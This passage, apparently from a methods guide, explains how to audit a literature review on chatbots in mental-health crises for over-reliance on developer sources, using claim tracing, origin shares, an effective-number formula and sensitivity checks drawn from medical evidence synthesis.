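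Zhou and colleagues present their tool as preparation for work with affected communities, not a replacement for it. A city could use it to notice that it had overlooked foster parents, or that out-of-date records might cause refusals. Someone would then have to find foster parents to interview and ask the ombudsman's office whether it had seen such a refusal.

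## How to check a body of sources for missing perspectives

Anyone with a reading list or a literature review can check whose evidence it depends on. The check counts claims instead of documents, because one article can contain evidence from several actors and many articles can repeat the evidence of one. It has seven steps:

1. Split the text into claims.
2. Trace each claim to its origin.
3. Record what the origin could observe and what interest it has.
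4. Compute each group's share of the claims.
5. Search for the groups that are missing or nearly missing.
6. Repeat the analysis without the largest origin.
7. Report what changed.

Suppose a researcher has written a review of how chatbots respond to users in a mental health crisis. It contains 100 claims, each with a source, and reaches several conclusions.

### Tracing claims to their origins

A claim is a statement that could be true or false on its own. The sentence "In May the company added a safeguard that stops 90% of harmful replies" contains two claims, one about what the company did and one about how well the safeguard works. They need different evidence, so the researcher lists them separately.

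She then opens the source she cited for each claim and follows its references until she reaches whoever made the observation or statement. She traces test scores the same way. Reuel and colleagues give the example "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH". The score is the accuracy on one part of one test, MATH-500, in a collection called Artificial Analysis, but it sounds like a result for a whole family of mathematics tests. Saving a copy of each web page also helps. Michels and colleagues saved copies for their review of AI-assisted programming, and people later revised or withdrew several of the claims they had collected.

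The researcher's review cites five news reports for the 90% figure. All five appeared within two days of a post on the company's blog, give the same number and quote the same vice-president. They share one origin, so together they provide no more evidence that the safeguard works than the post does.

*Collecting data* (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024), a chapter in the handbook of the medical review network Cochrane, requires reviewers to group all reports of the same study and count the study once. Reviewers match reports by details such as registration number, sponsor, location, dates and number of participants. AI news has no registration numbers, but reports can be matched by a shared figure, model version or quotation.

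Li and colleagues also tell reviewers to keep the secondary reports, because they may contain extra information. In the example, one of the five reporters added a separate claim with its own origin by asking a counsellor from a crisis charity to try the chatbot, which gave him a helpline number that no longer worked.

The table shows who published each of the researcher's 100 claims and where the claim originated. If a claim appears in several publications, she enters the publisher type of the one she cited first.

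| Publisher | Claims | From developers | From academics | From governments and nonprofits | From users, workers or communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News outlets | 34 | 26 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Developers | 31 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Academics | 21 | 2 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Governments and nonprofits | 14 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 20 | 15 | 5 |

Developers published 31% of the claims but were the origin of 60%. Counting by publisher also misses the five claims that came from users, workers and communities, because they published none of the sources. A reporter who tested the chatbot herself would also count as an origin, but no reporter did so here.

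### Recording interests and what the origin could see

For each claim the researcher notes what its origin was able to observe and what it might gain or lose. Three entries might look like this:

| Claim | Origin | What the origin could observe | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguard stops 90% of harmful replies | The company | Its own test conversations | Wants customers and regulators to trust the product |
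| The chatbot told a teenager to hide his plans | His mother | One saved conversation | Is suing the company |
| The chatbot gave a dead helpline number | A counsellor | His own conversation with it | Funding of his charity not stated |

"Not stated" in the last row doesn't mean "none". *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, by Lundh, Boutron and colleagues, describes a tool that separates missing information from a lack of conflicts. Reviewers judge whether a trial's funders or main researchers give reason for "notable concern", and separately whether they had enough information to judge. They can then compare results with and without the trials they have concerns about.

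Nonprofit groups need the same check as companies. *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)* (Petticrew, Glover and colleagues, 2023) cites a review which found that patient groups funded by drug or device companies tended to take positions that favored the sponsor. Such ties are often undisclosed, so a charity's claim may be less independent of industry than it appears.

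Petticrew and colleagues also advise reviewers to look for questions that researchers avoid. One of their examples is a review of drinking among sexual and gender minorities. A charity funded by the alcohol industry paid for the review, which covered how common drinking was, how it changed over people's lives and which interventions existed, but not what drives it, despite growing research on alcohol marketing to these groups. A review of chatbots could similarly examine users' loneliness in detail without considering whether the product's design encourages long conversations.

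### Why trust grades don't replace origins

Michels and colleagues gave their highest trust grade to peer-reviewed papers, independent research reports, and newspapers and magazines. They graded preprints slightly lower, technology blogs in the middle, and vendors' publications lowest. This is better than treating all sources alike, and they disclose their method. But a grade based on publication type can differ from the grade a source's origin deserves.

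The trial behind the claim that GitHub Copilot makes programmers 55% faster appears twice in the table of productivity claims, with a low grade as a post on GitHub's blog and a medium grade as a preprint. The table includes a note that both describe the same trial, but a reader who counted rows would count it as two separate sources.

Their entry on the payments company Klarna has a different problem, because the two accounts it grades both came from the company. In 2024 Klarna announced that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents. Its chief executive later told Bloomberg that the company's focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring people again. Michels and colleagues gave the press release a low grade and the later reporting a high one. The admission is more believable mainly because it embarrassed the company, and that reason belongs in the column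 on interests.

The researcher should keep each group's share of the claims and her judgements of the quality of the evidence in separate columns, rather than multiply each claim by a trust score and add up the results. A single score mixes facts with arbitrary judgements and can hide the reasons why studies differ. The training slides in Cochrane's *Risk of bias assessments* quote the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, who called quality scoring "subjectivity masquerading as objectivity". A group's share doesn't measure quality, since a group with 60% of the claims may have supplied the best evidence or the worst.

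### Shares and the effective number of origins

The researcher's shares are 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%. Dividing each by a benchmark gives the representation ratio. To measure how concentrated the whole list is, she can calculate the effective number of origin groups, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

*N* = 1 / (0.60² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.05²) = 1 / 0.425 ≈ 2.4

*N* would be 4 if all four groups had equal shares and 1 if one group supplied everything. The list is therefore about as concentrated as one with 2.4 groups of equal size. Ecologists use the same formula to measure species diversity.

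*N* is useful for comparing drafts of the same review, but it has two weaknesses. It doesn't identify the dominant group, so it would still be 2.4 if users had supplied 60 claims and developers 5. It also barely changes when a small group disappears. If the five claims from users, workers and communities had come from governments instead, *N* would fall only from 2.4 to 2.3. Anyone who reports *N* should therefore print each group's share next to it.

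*N* also depends on how the researcher draws and labels the groups. If she counted three developers with 20 claims each as separate groups, *N* would rise to 5.4 out of 6 without any change in the evidence, so she should settle the groups before counting. Some claims will be hard to label, such as one from a university paper with two authors at a developer. If a second person moved six such claims from academics to developers, *N* would fall to 2.1. Having the second person label a sample independently would show how much the result depends on one reader's judgement.

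### Searching for the missing actors

Judging by the shares, the missing group is users, workers and communities. The researcher found her sources by searching in English for phrases such as "AI safety" and "crisis safeguards". Companies use these terms, but a mother is more likely to write that an app "told my son not to tell me". A new search should use the words that the missing group would use, and include places where their accounts appear, such as court filings, ombudsmen's reports, union surveys and support groups' websites.

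In its standards for medical reviews, Cochrane similarly advises reviewers to search "grey literature", such as reports and dissertations, as well as earlier reviews of the same subject. Earlier reviews save time, but if they also relied only on searches for company terms, their reference lists will have the same gap.

Collections such as the AI Incident Database and Mushkani's map of participatory projects probably already favour English-language material, so searching them only in English narrows the evidence further. Automatic translation helps a researcher read a page in Spanish or Hindi, but to find the page she needs the words that speakers of the language use, so it's worth asking a native speaker to write the search terms.

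AI search tools, which answer a question in prose and cite a selection of pages, can make the imbalance worse. They may find a company's free, clearly written web page more easily than a scanned court document or a podcast. They may also cite a news report without saying that its only source was the company. A tool's developer may be one of the companies under review. How much this matters probably varies between tools, and the researcher usually can't see which pages a tool passed over.

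Michels and colleagues used AI-assisted search to fill gaps and to trace claims to their primary sources. Tracing is the safer use, because the researcher can open the suggested page and check for the claim. Filling gaps is harder to check, because the researcher won't notice a gap that the tool also misses. They name Anthropic's Claude as their AI assistant, and Anthropic's products are among those they review. This doesn't show bias, but they don't report which sources the tool contributed, so readers can't test for it. A simple test is to put the same question to two AI tools and a library database, in two languages, and compare the origins of the sources each returns.

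In the example, the new searches produce 12 more claims, 8 from users and their families and 4 from helpline staff. Developers' share falls from 60% to 54%, the share of users, workers and communities rises from 5% to 15%, and *N* rises to 2.8. The content of the new claims matters more than these numbers. Two Spanish-speaking users had posted conversations in which the safeguard never appeared, which suggests that it may not work properly in Spanish. The original review contained no claims about this possibility.

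### Claims that can rest on one origin

A developer's own statements are enough to establish what it said and what its policy is, but not what happened outside the company or how well something works.

| Claim | Is the developer's word enough? | Possible second origin |
|---|---|---|
| The company announced a safeguard in May | Yes | Not needed |
| Company policy is to suggest a helpline | Yes | Not needed |
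| The company reported that its safeguard stopped 90% of harmful replies in a test | Yes | Not needed |
| The safeguard stops 90% of harmful replies in ordinary use | No | A test by outsiders, donated chat logs |
| The chatbot follows the policy | No | Users' conversations, a regulator's inspection |
| Serious harm is rare | No | A random-sample survey, hospital records |

In software security, a second source can correct or support a company's claims about its own AI. In May 2026 Anthropic's model Mythos examined curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and reported five security flaws as confirmed. According to Michels and colleagues, only one survived review by curl's maintainers. The company AISLE said its AI system had found all twelve flaws fixed in a January 2026 update to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program. OpenSSL's maintainers accepted five of the system's proposed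 fixes, so this claim has some support from outside AISLE. OpenAI is still the only source for its claim that its own tool found 792 critical flaws.

Reuel and colleagues found that when more than one organisation had published a result for the same model and measure, the results differed by more than their 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Differences in test settings can explain some of this, so disagreement doesn't prove that anyone was wrong, but a reader with only one of the results wouldn't know that they differed.

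If only the developer can observe a fact, such as how many of its staff use an unreleased model, the researcher should include the claim, name the developer in the sentence, and add that outsiders have not been able to check it.

The same rules apply to everyone else. A user's account is enough to establish what a chatbot wrote to her, particularly if she saved the conversation, but not how often this happens. People can also be mistaken about how AI affects them. In a METR trial that Michels and colleagues describe, 16 experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had actually taken 19% longer.

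### Repeating the analysis without the largest origin

Research on drug trials supports this step. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared trials of drugs and medical devices by source of funding. Industry-sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked. If 50 of 100 independent trials found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored trials were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The evidence on harms was too uncertain to show whether there was a difference.

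Ordinary quality checks didn't explain the gap. Sponsored trials did as well as others on the standard measures of bias, and better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment). A company can run a careful trial and still get a flattering result by comparing its drug with a weak alternative. An AI developer could do the same by testing a safeguard on easy prompts. The gap might also arise partly because companies test drugs that are more likely to work. For that reason, and because AI companies don't follow the standard trial designs that make drug studies comparable, the figure of 1.27 can't be applied to AI.

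Not every study finds such a difference. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* covers 67 trials of ingredients added to infant formula and reports no significant link between funding and conclusions. But 32 of the 40 industry-sponsored trials were positive (80%), compared with 7 of the 11 that declared other funding (64%). The ratio of about 1.26 is close to those in the larger review, so there may have been too few trials to detect a difference.

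Repeating the calculation without the trials in question shows how much the result depends on them. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Drug Trials With Financial Conflict of Interests*, did this for a sample of Cochrane meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies. Without the trials that had financial conflicts of interest, 13.16% of conclusions about effectiveness and 11.11% of those about major side effects changed, but none of those about serious side effects did. Most conclusions stayed the same, but a reader couldn't have known in advance which ones would change.

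Excluding a group of sources can also leave too little evidence to support a conclusion. In *Efficacy of probiotic intervention in unmedicated depression*, five of the six trials had industry funding, and without them the benefit was no longer statistically significant. The remaining trial found an improvement of 0.21 standard deviations, with a margin of error ranging from a worthwhile benefit to slight harm. A separate check, which left out only the trial that combined probiotics with another treatment, found an average improvement of 0.27. The independent trial therefore doesn't contradict the others, but it is too imprecise to confirm them. The benefit lacks independent support, but this doesn't show that probiotics don't work.

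The researcher in the example now removes all 60 developer claims and looks at each of her conclusions again.

| Conclusion | Evidence left without developers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots sometimes give harmful replies to users in crisis | University tests, a charity's reports, saved conversations | Survives |
| The new safeguard stops most harmful replies | Two conversations in Spanish in which it didn't appear | Fails; becomes "the company reports 90% in its own test, and two users describe failures in Spanish" |
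| Serious harm is rare | A charity's case reports, which can't show how common harm is | Unresolved; becomes "developers estimate that it is rare, and nobody else has measured it" |
| Company policy is to suggest a helpline | None | The test doesn't apply, because the company is the authority on its policy |

She should also check whether the remaining evidence is independent. If the university tests had used the company's prompts and scores, she would have to exclude them too. It's worth repeating the exercise without the academics, and without the single company that supplied most claims, since a conclusion can depend just as heavily on one laboratory or one campaign group.

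### Reporting the result

A short note at the end of the review can give the shares by origin, the searches for missing groups, and the conclusions that changed. An appendix can list every claim and its label so that readers can dispute individual decisions. The researcher should also disclose her funding and any access a developer gave her. In medicine, Hansen, Lundh and colleagues (2019), in *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews*, advise readers to prefer reviews whose authors have no financial conflicts and to read the conclusions of other reviews with scepticism. Disclosure lets readers allow for an interest but doesn't remove its effect. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, about 90% of industry-sponsored trials with a publicly available full protocol favoured the sponsor, compared with 84% of those without one.

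The note should say which evidence is still missing, because weighting can't replace it. The researcher could count each of her original five claims from users, workers and communities five times, but she would still know only what those five claims contain. As with survey weighting, this would help only if the people she didn't hear from had the same things to say. Removing a company's claims also can't recover what the company never published. In one paper, for example, Facebook employees reported a substantial drop in hate speech after the company acted against it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who discuss that paper, know of no published Facebook research on measures that failed, so outsiders can't tell whether the reported action was the company's first attempt or only the first that seemed to work.

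A medical example is *Negative pressure wound therapy*, a review of a treatment that applies suction to wounds. One manufacturer sponsored about two thirds of the randomised trials, and the reviewers could not obtain some unpublished results. Leaving out the manufacturer's trials would have changed the balance of the published evidence but not supplied the missing results.

The note should also record searches that found nothing. If the researcher looked for accounts from data workers who label crisis conversations and found none, she should list the languages, search terms and organisations she tried. A reader who knows of a union survey in Swahili can then see that she missed it.
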